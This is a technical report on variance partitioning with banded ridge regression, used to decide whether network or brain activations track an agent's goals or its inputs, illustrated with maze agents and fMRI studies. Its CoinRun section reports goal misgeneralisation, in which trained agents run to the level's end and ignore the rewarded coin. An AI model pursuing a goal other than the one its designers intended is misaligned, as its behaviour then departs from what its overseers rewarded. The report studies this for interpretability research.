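# Variance partitioning across feature spaces: attributing neural activations to goals or inputs

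## What is measured: activations, sets of features and explained variance

Variance partitioning is a statistical method for dividing the variation in a measured quantity among overlapping sets of possible explanations. Neuroscientists use it on brain recordings to find out what kind of information accounts for the activity at each recorded site. The same calculation works on artificial neural networks, where it is hard to tell whether activity depends on what the system is trying to bring about or on what it currently perceives. Variance partitioning can help separate these two explanations.

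An agent, in this example a neural network, controls a character in a simulated maze. As the character walks towards a red door, one hidden unit (an element between the network's input and output) is strongly active. The unit may track the goal of reaching the door, or it may track the sight of red, in which case it would be just as active when the character passes a red door on its way somewhere else. "Goal" here means only the outcome that the agent's behaviour steers towards, and doesn't imply that the agent has desires.

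A simple correlation cannot show whether a unit responds to the agent's goal or to its visual input. Suppose the agent usually heads for the red door when one is in view, so that the goal and the sight of red are both present or both absent on 95% of time steps. If each is present half the time, the correlation between them is 0.9. If the unit depends only on the goal, plus some independent noise, and correlates with the goal at 0.8, it will correlate with the sight of red at 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), although seeing red has no effect on it. A researcher who checked only colour would mistake the unit for a red detector. Checking both and picking the higher correlation is not much safer, because if the researcher's record of the goal is wrong on 5% of time steps, the goal correlation also drops to 0.72 and the two are tied. Picking one also rules out the possibility that the unit responds to both.

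### Units and feature spaces

A unit is a measured element whose activity a researcher wants to explain. In an artificial network, it can be a single neuron or a direction in a layer, which is a weighted combination of neurons. In a brain, it can be a recorded neuron or a voxel, a small block of tissue in which functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. A unit's activation is its numerical value at one moment or for one input.

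Activations are compared with features, which are numbers that describe the situation at the same moment, such as whether red is in view, how far away the door is, or which door the agent is heading for. A feature space is a set of features that together express one hypothesis about what the unit represents. In *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) give examples of feature spaces that describe the stimulus, such as labels for the objects and actions in a video, and others that describe the task, such as a person's progress during navigation or the behavioural state of a player in a video game. The method is therefore not limited to perception. In *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*, Holdgraf, Rieger and colleagues (2017) similarly allow a "stimulus feature" to be an experimental condition or an internal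 state in models that predict features from brain activity.

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a unit's activations from features. Researchers usually keep it linear in the features, because a more flexible regression could derive other features from the ones it is given. For example, pixels contain everything needed to work out that a picture shows a dog, so a flexible enough regression on pixels could predict a unit that responds to dogs, and researchers would attribute the unit's variance to pixels. Similarly, if the agent receives its goal as a written instruction, a flexible regression on the input could reconstruct the goal, and researchers would attribute the goal's variance to perception. A linear regression cannot do that reconstruction. The features themselves can still come from any computation, even a highly nonlinear one.

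### Fitting the model: least squares and ridge

The list y holds one unit's activations at n moments, and the table X has a row for each moment and a column for each of p features. The model is y ≈ Xb, where b holds one weight per feature. Ordinary least squares finds the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xb‖².

This works well only when the features vary independently. In the maze, goal and redness nearly always rise and fall together, so the data determine the sum of their weights well but the difference poorly. Solving for b means dividing by the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1.9 (both features move together) and 0.1 (they move in opposite directions). Dividing by 0.1 magnifies the noise along that direction, so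 a slightly different sample can turn a large positive weight into a negative one. With more features than moments, some eigenvalues are exactly zero. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and most of them predict new data badly.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of the weights and minimises

‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A large weight now raises the total unless it lowers the error by more. In the algebra, λ adds the same amount to every eigenvalue before the division. With a λ equivalent to 0.5 in the units above, 1.9 and 0.1 become 2.4 and 0.6, and the ratio between them falls from 19 to 4. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe the penalty as a prior assumption, namely that the weights come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

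Researchers also have to choose λ from the data, usually by cross-validation. If λ is too small, the model fits noise, and if it is too large, the model predicts less well than it could. Researchers list candidate values across several orders of magnitude, fit the model with each value on one part of the data, and score it on another part. They repeat this over several divisions of the data and keep the value with the best average score. They then use that value to fit the model on all of the training data.

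Because of the penalty, the weights don't reliably show which features a unit depends on. The unit that depends only on the goal has a true weight of 1 on the goal and 0 on redness. With the heavy λ just used, ridge regression estimates these weights as about 0.48 and 0.31, even with unlimited data. It spreads the weight over both features because two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against reading weights as contributions for this reason, and for the more general reason that a predictor's weight depends on which other predictors are in the model. Variance partitioning therefore compares how well models predict instead of interpreting individual weights. It also commonly replaces the single λ with banded ridge regression, which gives each feature space its own penalty.

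### Scoring the model: R² on held-out data

The score is R², the explained variance:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the activation at moment i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for that moment, and ȳ is the mean activation. The fraction compares the model's squared error with that of predicting the mean every time. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts only as well as the mean scores 0.

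R² can be negative. Suppose the unit's activations at three moments are 2, 4 and 6, so the mean is 4 and the denominator is 8. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 give a squared error of 2 and an R² of 0.75. Predictions of 6, 4 and 2 give a squared error of 32 and an R² of −3. A least-squares model with a constant term can't have a negative R² on the data it was fitted to, because it could get an R² of zero by setting every other weight to zero and predicting the mean. It can have a negative R² on new data, which is often a sign that the model has learned noise.

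R² must be computed on held-out data, meaning data not used to fit the weights or choose λ, because a model with thousands of features can score close to 1 on its training data while capturing nothing about the unit. For least squares on training data, the variance of the predictions and the variance of the errors add up exactly to the variance of the unit, so R² is a share of that variance. On held-out data, or with a penalty, they need not add up, which makes "explained variance" a less exact term. The field uses it anyway, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge.

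Kriegeskorte and Douglas tie the scope of any claim to the population from which the held-out test data come. A model of the maze agent that predicts well on unseen moments in familiar mazes supports a claim about those mazes. A claim about the goal of reaching doors in general requires a test set with new mazes, and preferably doors of other colours.

A high R² on the right test set is evidence that the unit's activity lies in the space that the features span, but the researcher's labels for the axes of that space are a further assumption. Any two features can be replaced by their sum and their difference, and least squares will make exactly the same predictions. Adding a penalty narrows the range of equivalent descriptions but doesn't reduce it to one. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for the mistake of taking a model's success as confirmation of the particular features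 in it.

When the two models of the maze agent are fitted separately with plenty of data, the goal model has an R² of 0.64 and the redness model has an R² of 0.52, the squares of the two correlations. These add up to 1.16, which is more than the total variance of 1, so the two models must explain some of the same variance. The separate fits aren't enough to calculate how much, so the researcher has to fit both feature spaces in one model and then see what each adds. This is how the method calculates unique and shared variance.

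### Encoding models and probes

Most work on what artificial networks represent uses probes, or decoding models, which predict a feature from activations rather than activations from features. For example, a researcher could train a probe on the maze agent's whole hidden layer and test whether it recovers the agent's goal.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, explain how the two directions differ. A probe tests whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, regardless of what else makes them vary, while an encoding model measures how much of their variation the feature accounts for. The two methods can give very different results, as two made-up units show. Let g be the agent's goal, +1 for the red door and −1 for the blue one, and let s be some aspect of the scene, also +1 or −1 and independent of the goal. Unit A has the activation g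 + 7s, and unit B has the activation s.

A linear probe that subtracts seven times B from A recovers the goal g exactly. The variance of A is 1 + 49 = 50, and the goal supplies only 1 of that, so an encoding model with the goal as its only feature explains 2% of A's variance and none of B's. The probe puts its largest weight on B, which has no information about the goal, because B cancels the scene's contribution to A.

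Something close to this happens in real networks. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) both decoded features from activations and predicted activations from features in wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers. In the model's basic version, probes at the best layer for each task identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%. The study then used ridge regression on about 230,000 short frames of audio to predict the activations from acoustic, phonetic, speaker, grammatical and word features together, and removed one set of features at a time. Removing the phonetic features hurt the prediction more than removing speaker identity did, even though the probes had identified the speaker more accurately.

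The gap was widest in a version trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, a probe could still recover speech sounds well above the baseline, yet phonetic features explained a negligible part of the variance. Without the speaker features, the remaining features explained almost nothing. Shen and colleagues are careful about the rankings because a set with more or richer features tends to show a larger contribution. The same caution applies when comparing goal features with image features.

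Probes have another weakness when used to study goals. When each layer of a network computes only from the layer before it, a sufficiently powerful probe can decode from an early layer any feature that is decodable from a later one, because later layers cannot add information about the input. Decoding a feature from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network has computed it by that layer. Neuroscientists call this mistake "decoding from the retina", because objects can be decoded from the retina even though the retina does not recognise them. Similarly, if the maze agent reads its goal from an instruction on the screen, the goal is decodable from the raw pixels.

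A probe is still the right tool for checking whether information is present at all, for example whether a speech model's activations reveal who is speaking. A restricted probe can also show whether a later layer could easily read out a feature. The 2% in unit A might drive the agent's choices, because a later layer can perform the same subtraction as the probe, but regression in either direction doesn't show whether a later layer does so.

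### Where the method comes from

Statisticians developed a method for splitting explained variance in multiple regression in the late 1960s. The method is called commonality analysis, and *Commonality Analysis* (2001) traces it to Newton and Spurrell. Ecologists faced the same problem because neighbouring sites tend to have similar soil and similar plants, which makes it hard to separate the effects of location and environment on what grows there. *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation* (Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau, 1992) proposed a way to partition the variation in species abundance into independent components.

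The version of variance partitioning in this report comes from fMRI research. Researchers record brain activity while people watch films or listen to stories, then fit a separate encoding model to each voxel, often around 100,000 of them. Ridge regression suits that scale because the step that takes the most computation, inverting the matrix of features, is the same for every voxel. It is also the same for every unit in a network layer, which may have thousands. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* by Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023) lists variance partitioning among the standard ways to identify which parts of a stimulus description predict brain activity.

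### Why behaviour is not enough

Regressions can be useful because an agent's behaviour doesn't always show what it is after. If every exit in the training mazes has a red door, an agent that steers towards exits takes the same paths as one that steers towards red things, so watching them in those mazes can't tell them apart. A maze with a blue exit would, but someone has to think of building it, and in a less artificial setting nobody can list every such test.

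Knowing the training objective that the builders wrote down doesn't settle the matter either, because both agents would earn full reward. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who argue for applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks, grant that a network's objective is known in a way that a brain's is not, but point out that large networks have capacities well beyond the task that trained them. They also hold that a network's algorithms are difficult to infer from behaviour alone, because different internal processes can produce the same outputs. They are no more optimistic about using internal activity alone, and favour measuring both. The same reasoning seems to hold for inferring goals.

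He and colleagues describe encoding models as "comparatively absent" from interpretability research, the study of how networks produce their outputs. They see promise in these models partly because a researcher can enter every feature known to be present in a layer and use the unexplained variance to measure how much is not yet understood. The method also suits artificial networks better than brains, because a researcher can record every unit and alter activations more precisely than any experiment on a living brain allows.

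Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* describes the sequence of work for fMRI. Adapted to an artificial network, with checks and an intervention added at the end, the steps are:

1. Choose goal, input and nuisance features (features included only to keep their variance from going to the wrong set), and collect data in which goals and inputs come apart.
2. Record the activations and compute the features for the same moments.
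3. Set aside test data.
4. Fit one model on all the feature spaces, choosing the penalties by cross-validation.
5. Compute R² on the test data and divide it among the feature spaces.
6. Check that the division is not an artefact of the data or the fit.
7. Change the activations on purpose and observe what happens to the behaviour.

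## Choosing goal and input features, and collecting data that separates them

A joint model can divide a unit's variance only among the features a researcher enters, and it can separate two sets of features only if they differ in the data. The researcher enters three kinds of features. Goal features describe what the system is trying to bring about, input features describe what it currently perceives, and nuisance features cover other influences, such as elapsed time.

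### Turning a goal into numbers

A feature that never changes can't explain any variance. If the maze agent heads for the red door throughout the recording, for example, the column for that goal holds the same number in every row. The researcher needs either an agent that pursues different goals at different times or a goal feature that changes while the agent pursues a single goal, such as the remaining distance to the door.

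The simplest goal feature is the instructed target. In one-hot coding, each possible target gets a column, with a 1 if it is the current target and a 0 otherwise. Using this feature assumes that the agent pursues the target it was given. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through text grids towards a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Such moves were rare, but labelling them with the goal square as the target may be wrong, so researchers should check the labels against behaviour.

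Another option is the target's location. Two features, its row and column numbers, can capture activity that rises or falls steadily across the grid, but not a unit that is most active when the target is near the centre. Using one feature per cell can capture any pattern, but needs more data. Location relative to the agent ("three cells to the left") tests a different hypothesis from location on the map, and needs its own features.

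Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe identified 75.7% of cells correctly and a linear probe 39.1%. They take this gap as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly, but I don't think it shows that.

The linear probe received the activations and the coordinates of the cell in question, and it could only add a contribution from each. Whether the goal is in that cell depends on whether the goal location encoded in the activations matches the coordinates, and no such sum can express a match, however the model stores the location. Location columns could therefore still predict the units linearly. The reconstructed goal was, on average, less than two cells from the true one even on 15 × 15 grids, so columns that each cover a small neighbourhood may suit this model better than one column per cell.

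Distance to the target, or progress towards it, presupposes that direction doesn't matter. A value estimate, which is the reward the agent can expect from its current position, often presupposes the same. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, show this with an agent on a line of whole numbers that pays a cost of 1 for every step until it reaches its goal. If the agent is at s and the goal is at g, the best achievable value is

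V(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of −2.71 whether it lies to the left or the right. The agent must move in opposite directions in the two cases, but a distance or value column is identical in both. A unit that signals "goal to the left" would look unrelated to the goal. The signed difference s − g avoids this, because it preserves direction and the value can still be calculated from it.

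Planned next steps can also serve as goal features, provided that the agent has a plan and its later actions reveal it. Arghal and colleagues used the model's later actions as labels. Their best probe predicted the next action with 41.5% accuracy from activations recorded before the model reasoned about the task, and 66.5% from activations recorded afterwards. Accuracy at reconstructing the grid fell from 75% to 60% over the same interval, so the choice of when to record affects which goal features can predict anything. The next action is also a poor marker of the goal. In a corridor, every goal ahead requires the same step, so a unit that only produces the forward step would be mistaken for a goal unit.

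Some goals have no target. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) defines a goal as a preference over sequences of experience. The paper estimates from rats' choices how heavily each animal weighted larger drinks, shorter waits and the right-hand side. These weights are constant for each animal, so they can't serve as goal features within one animal's recording, but the running total of weighted outcomes can.

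### Describing the input and the nuisances

Pixels are the most literal input features, but a linear model on pixels assumes that a unit adds up brightness at fixed positions on the screen. It will miss a unit that responds to a door anywhere in view, and if the agent usually heads for visible doors, the analysis may wrongly attribute that unit's activity to the goal features. Embeddings, the activations of a separately trained vision model, reduce this risk because they describe what objects an image contains. Using them assumes that a model trained on other pictures, often photographs, can make useful distinctions in a cartoon maze.

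For a language model, the usual minimum is the current token, the word or piece of a word that the model is processing. Earlier text then doesn't count as current input. The current token alone can still account for a good deal. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compared representations of single words with those from BERT, a language model that uses the whole sentence to represent each word. It measured how much each revealed about parts of speech, such as noun or verb. BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of the eleven languages tested.

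Typical nuisance features are the agent's actions, the time elapsed and the identity of the level. Distance to the goal shrinks as time passes, so a unit that only counts steps will appear to track progress unless the model includes a time column. Level identity, with one column per level, accounts for anything constant within a level, such as its colour scheme. If every level has only one goal, this includes the goal, because adding up the columns of all the red-door levels reproduces the red-door column exactly. The goal therefore has to vary within levels to explain any variance of its own. Variance due to a poorly measured feature can also be attributed to a correlated feature that was measured well.

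### Why a full description of the input explains everything

The main conceptual difficulty is that a deterministic network computes its activations from its input and nothing else. In symbols,

hₜ = F(x₁, …, xₜ, h₀)

where hₜ is the activation at time t, x₁ to xₜ are all the inputs up to then, h₀ is the initial state and F is the network's own computation. If the agent picks actions at random from a set of probabilities, the actions it picked can count as part of the history. Anyone with the complete record and a flexible enough regression could reproduce F and predict every activation with an R² of 1. Goal features would then add nothing, even in a network that pursues goals with great consistency.

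Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about BERT, whose representations contain no more information than the sentence itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) adds, however, that processing can make that information more useful to a later model.

"Goal rather than input" should therefore mean only that these goal features linearly explain some of a unit's activity that these particular input features don't. The result depends on both sets of features. Suppose that the maze agent's first frame displays the word "red" or "blue" and later frames don't. With only the current frame as input, the goal features might add 0.30 to a unit's R². If the researcher also includes the word from the first frame as an input feature, the addition drops to zero, although the network and its activity are the same. The first analysis tests whether the unit carries the goal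 beyond what is in the current view, while the second also controls for the instruction.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends declaring the restricted set of inputs in advance and comparing probe scores with a floor, which is what those inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several scientific studies. After a change in the kind of data, a probe's R² for a quantity needed in the calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so most of the decline came from the data rather than from the network representing the quantity less well.

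*Conditional probing* (2021) also measures information beyond a declared baseline, by comparing a probe that receives only the baseline with one that receives the baseline and the activations. Both methods predict a feature from activations, but a similar baseline is useful for encoding models. Before recording any activations, a researcher can regress each goal feature on the input and nuisance features. If R² is near 1, the data can't separate the goal feature from the others, however many units the researcher records. Where there is no single right choice of inputs, Garg suggests a series of growing sets. For the maze agent, these could be the current pixels, then pixels and embeddings, then pixels, embeddings and the instruction. If the goal still contributes after controlling for each of the first two sets but not the third, that pattern is easier to interpret than any one of the results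 alone.

### When the goal is part of the input

Many agents receive their goal as an instruction or can see their target throughout. In the grids that Arghal and colleagues used, a symbol marked the goal square in the text at every step. A one-hot description of the whole grid would contain a column for "goal symbol in this cell" identical to the column for "goal in this cell", and a regression cannot separate the effects of identical columns. Leaving the symbol out of the input features does not solve the problem, because a unit that responds to the symbol would then count as a goal unit.

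When the target is visible, researchers can separate goal features from input features by showing several candidate objects and changing which one the agent must reach. If a key and a lamp are always in view and each is the target in half of the runs, the cell containing the key is the target cell only half of the time. Arghal and colleagues' useless key provides half of this design, because the key is visible but never the assigned goal. They also swapped the agent's starting square with the goal square, which preserves the walls and the length of the best path, and found no significant change in performance. A researcher who reused those pairs to study activations would also need grids in which only the goal moves, because the swap moves both the start and the goal.

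When a written instruction specifies the goal, the wording has to vary independently of the goal. "Go to the red door" and "go to the door by the window" can refer to the same door, while "go to the door on the left" can refer to different doors in different rooms. If a unit's activation tracks the target door across these wordings, the unit is not just responding to particular words.

Researchers can also help separate goal from input by showing the instruction briefly and recording activations after it has gone, so that the current frame no longer contains it. This requires a network with memory. A transformer usually keeps the instruction in its context, the text it can still draw on, so the instruction is absent from the current token but not from the input. Even in a network with memory, a unit active during the delay may encode the instruction's appearance instead of its meaning. Researchers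 can distinguish the two by using two different instructions for each goal.

### Crossing four goals with four scenes

The general remedy is a crossed design, in which every goal occurs in every scene. Researchers can then measure the effect of the goal or the scene while holding the other fixed.

Take a grid world with four rooms, each containing a red, a blue, a green and a yellow door. An instruction names one door and disappears, and the researcher records the activations before the agent moves. All 16 combinations occur equally often. Unit A's activity is the sum of a goal effect (3, 1, −1 or −3 for the four doors in that order), a scene effect (1, −1, 1 or −1 for the four rooms) and noise with a variance of 4. Its average activations are:

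| Goal | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Red door | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Blue door | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Green door | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Yellow door | −2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

The goal effect has a variance of 5, the scene effect 1, and the noise 4, for a total of 10. Given plenty of data, a regression on one-hot goal columns alone has an R² of 0.5, one on scene columns alone 0.1, and one on both 0.6. The two separate scores add up to the joint score because goal and scene are uncorrelated.

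Now suppose the agent only seeks the red door in room 1, the blue door in room 2, the green door in room 3 and the yellow door in room 4. Only the diagonal of the table remains, with averages of 4, 0, 0 and −4. Their variance is 8 out of a total of 12, so goal columns alone, scene columns alone and both together all have an R² of 0.67. A unit B with the goal and scene effects swapped, so that it depends mainly on the scene, would produce the same four averages. More data of this kind would never distinguish A from B, whereas the crossed design gives them opposite results.

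Partial crossing helps, but it gives less precise estimates of goal effects than a balanced design. If each goal occurs in its usual room 85% of the time and is otherwise spread evenly over the other rooms, the scene predicts 64% of the variance in the goal columns. The remaining 36% is enough to separate goal effects from scene effects, but the sampling variance of the estimated goal effects is about 2.8 times (1/0.36) that of a balanced design with the same amount of data.

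Some units respond to combinations of goal and scene. If a noiseless unit is active only when the agent seeks the red door in room 1, goal columns explain 20% of its variance, scene columns explain 20%, and neither explains the remaining 60%. The researcher can capture that 60% by adding 16 columns, one for each combination. Without them, a unit that depends entirely on goal and scene would look mostly unexplained.

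Crossing goals with inputs is harder once the agent moves, because the goal then affects what the agent sees. An agent seeking the red door turns towards it, so red fills its view. Brain researchers have the same problem when they study taxi drivers navigating a virtual city or volunteers playing video games. With an artificial network, a researcher can record one sequence of frames and replay it under each of the four instructions, so the images are identical. But the replayed movements will match only one of the goals, and the network may respond to the mismatch.

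### CoinRun: when training never separated the candidates

Separating goal and input features matters most when training leaves an agent's goal ambiguous. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a version of CoinRun, a simple video game. In the original game, described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward comes from collecting a single coin at the far right.

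Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They sometimes collected it, but mostly because it lay in their path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

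In the training levels, distance to the coin and distance to the end of the level are nearly equal, so activations recorded there can't show which one a unit follows. Activations recorded in levels where the coin has been moved can separate the two. The researcher should not train the network on these levels, because that would produce a different agent. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalisation. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

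Even in the new levels, a unit that responds to the coin isn't necessarily a goal unit. The misgeneralising agent sees coins but never seeks them, so its data can't separate the two. Data from an agent trained with some randomly placed coins would allow a comparison between seeking the coin and only seeing it.

Langosco and colleagues studied agents with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. They ran a small crossed design on the critic's output, using 950 images to compare its estimates at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. A researcher who used the critic's estimate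 as the goal feature would therefore have described a different goal from the one the actor's behaviour suggests.

### Which features a learned goal follows

In CoinRun, the candidate goals are an object and a place, but they can also be two features of the same object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour more than the shape.

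Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object in a maze, some with one target and some with two targets in succession. The targets combined three colours with four shapes. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs from a larger set of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict the favoured object correctly in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

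On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. This reverses the result with the yellow line, perhaps because the particular features differed. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. The shape of a thin line may likewise have little influence on these networks. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

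Earlier training also affected preferences, since agents trained on one target and then another still favoured features of the first. For example, if both targets were red, the agent's preference for red grew stronger and it learned less about the second target's shape. Goal features for a network trained in stages should therefore include its earlier targets as well as its latest one.

The study also helps in choosing between separate features and combinations. Brown and Young measured the distance between predicted and actual choices. It was 0.368 when all outcomes were treated as equally likely, 0.125 when a colour score was added to a shape score for each agent, and 0.092 when every object had its own score. Separate colour and shape columns therefore seem a sensible starting point for goal features in mazes like these, with columns for particular combinations to capture what they miss.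 The evidence comes from behaviour in one type of network, trained once for each sequence of targets, so individual units could still follow a different scheme.

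## Fitting one model on all feature spaces with banded ridge regression

After choosing the feature spaces, the researcher fits them together in one regression. Ordinary ridge regression can do this, but it applies the same penalty to every weight, which works badly when the spaces differ greatly in size. Goal spaces are often small and input spaces large. For the maze agent, ten columns might describe the goal, while an embedding of the current frame might need 4,000. The difference can be larger in brain studies. For its navigation experiment, *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* fitted 16 features describing the meaning of what people saw alongside 28,101 features from 37 other spaces.

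### Why one penalty doesn't suit every space

In a simplified example, a unit has a variance of 1. The goal features account for 0.25 of it, the image features for another 0.25, and noise for the remaining 0.5. Every feature also has a variance of 1, no two features are correlated, and the researcher has recorded 8,000 moments.

The goal features' 0.25 comes from ten weights, so a typical squared weight is 0.025. The image features' 0.25 comes from 4,000 weights, so a typical squared weight is 0.0000625. In this simple case, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares weight by n/(n + λ), and the best λ is the noise variance divided by the typical squared weight. The best λ is therefore 20 for the goal features and 8,000 for the image features. The table shows how much each space would add, on average, to R² on new data with different penalties.

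| Penalty on goal features | Penalty on image features | R² from goal | R² from images | Total R² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20 | 0.249 | 0.001 | 0.251 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.187 | 0.125 | 0.312 |
| 4,010 | 4,010 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 0.249 | 0.125 | 0.374 |

(Totals may differ from the sums because of rounding.) With a penalty of 20 on all features, the estimate of each image weight contains an error about as large as the weight, so the image features barely improve the predictions. A penalty of 8,000 on all features halves the goal weights, which need almost no shrinking. The best single penalty is 4,010, but the model predicts less well with it than with separate penalties for the image and goal features.

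Even with separate penalties, held-out R² is biased towards small feature spaces, which here are usually the goal features. The two spaces account for equal shares of the unit's variance, but the image features get half as much credit in the last row because 8,000 moments aren't enough to estimate their 4,000 weights precisely.

The best penalty for a feature space depends on how many features it has. Dupré la Tour and colleagues add that it also depends on how those features vary together and how well they predict the unit.

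### The objective and its equivalent with rescaled features

With m feature spaces, banded ridge regression finds the weights that minimise

‖y − Σᵢ Xᵢbᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖bᵢ‖²

where Xᵢ is the table of features in space i, bᵢ holds their weights and λᵢ is the penalty on that space. Once the penalties are fixed, a single formula gives the answer:

b = (XᵀX + D)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X is all the tables side by side, and D is a diagonal matrix in which each λᵢ appears once for every feature in its space.

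The same model can be written as an ordinary ridge regression on rescaled features. If we multiply every column in space i by √(μ/λᵢ), for any positive number μ, we must multiply its weights by √(λᵢ/μ) to keep the same predictions. An ordinary ridge penalty of μ on the new weights then equals μ × (λᵢ/μ)‖bᵢ‖² = λᵢ‖bᵢ‖² for space i, which is the banded penalty. With μ = 20 in the maze example, the goal columns stay the same and the image columns shrink to a twentieth of their size.

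Ordinary ridge regression can therefore favour one feature space over another, because its results depend on the scale of the features. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the column by 100, which makes its effective penalty 10,000 times smaller. Standardising the columns removes this problem, but it doesn't correct for differences in the number of columns, such as when one feature space has 4,000 and another has ten.

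### What the penalties assume about the weights

In *Voxelwise encoding models with non-spherical multivariate normal priors* (2019), Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant extend the reading of the ridge penalty as a prior assumption, or prior, to several feature spaces. Assume that the weights in space i come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τᵢ², and that the noise is normal with variance σ². The most probable weights are then the ones that minimise

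‖y − Xb‖²/σ² + Σᵢ ‖bᵢ‖²/τᵢ²

Multiplying through by σ² gives the banded objective, with λᵢ = σ²/τᵢ². The penalties of 20 and 8,000 came from this formula.

Ordinary ridge regression assumes the same variance for every weight (a spherical prior). In the maze example, this means expecting the 4,000 image features to account for 400 times as much variance as the ten goal features. A researcher trying to find out which space matters more would not want to assume this in advance.

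*Improving predictive models using non-spherical Gaussian priors*, a conference paper by Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant, tested non-spherical priors on brain activity from three people watching natural films. The model combined motion-energy features, which measure movement in each part of the picture, with labels for the objects and actions on screen. With a spherical prior, which gives both feature spaces the same variance, the model predicted held-out brain activity poorly. Its predictions were far better when the two spaces had different variances.

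A prior can also link the weights within a space. In one study, two people listened to hours of stories, and the model had one column for each distinct word. It predicted much better with a prior that gave words with similar meanings similar weights than with one that treated all words as unrelated. Researchers can introduce such a prior without noticing. For example, adding the columns "canine" and "carnivore" to a column for "dog" has the same effect as assuming that related animals have similar weights. Likewise, adding an "any door on the left" column to the maze agent's door columns amounts to assuming that a unit responds similarly to all the doors on the left, even though the new column contains no new information.

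### From recorded activations to a score

The researcher sets test data aside before fitting anything, then computes each feature's mean and standard deviation on the training data and uses those values to standardize the test data too. Every other step that learns from data must also use only the training data. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used speech models' embeddings to predict recordings from electrodes in patients' brains. It first compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated columns with a few uncorrelated ones, and fitted that compression on the training data alone.

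Dividing each feature by its standard deviation is optional. Gallant Lab's tutorial *Fit a voxelwise encoding model with both WordNet and motion-energy features* subtracts each feature's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. The choice matters most for rare features. A binary feature that is 1 in only 1% of moments has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so dividing by it makes the feature ten times larger and its effective penalty about 100 times weaker.

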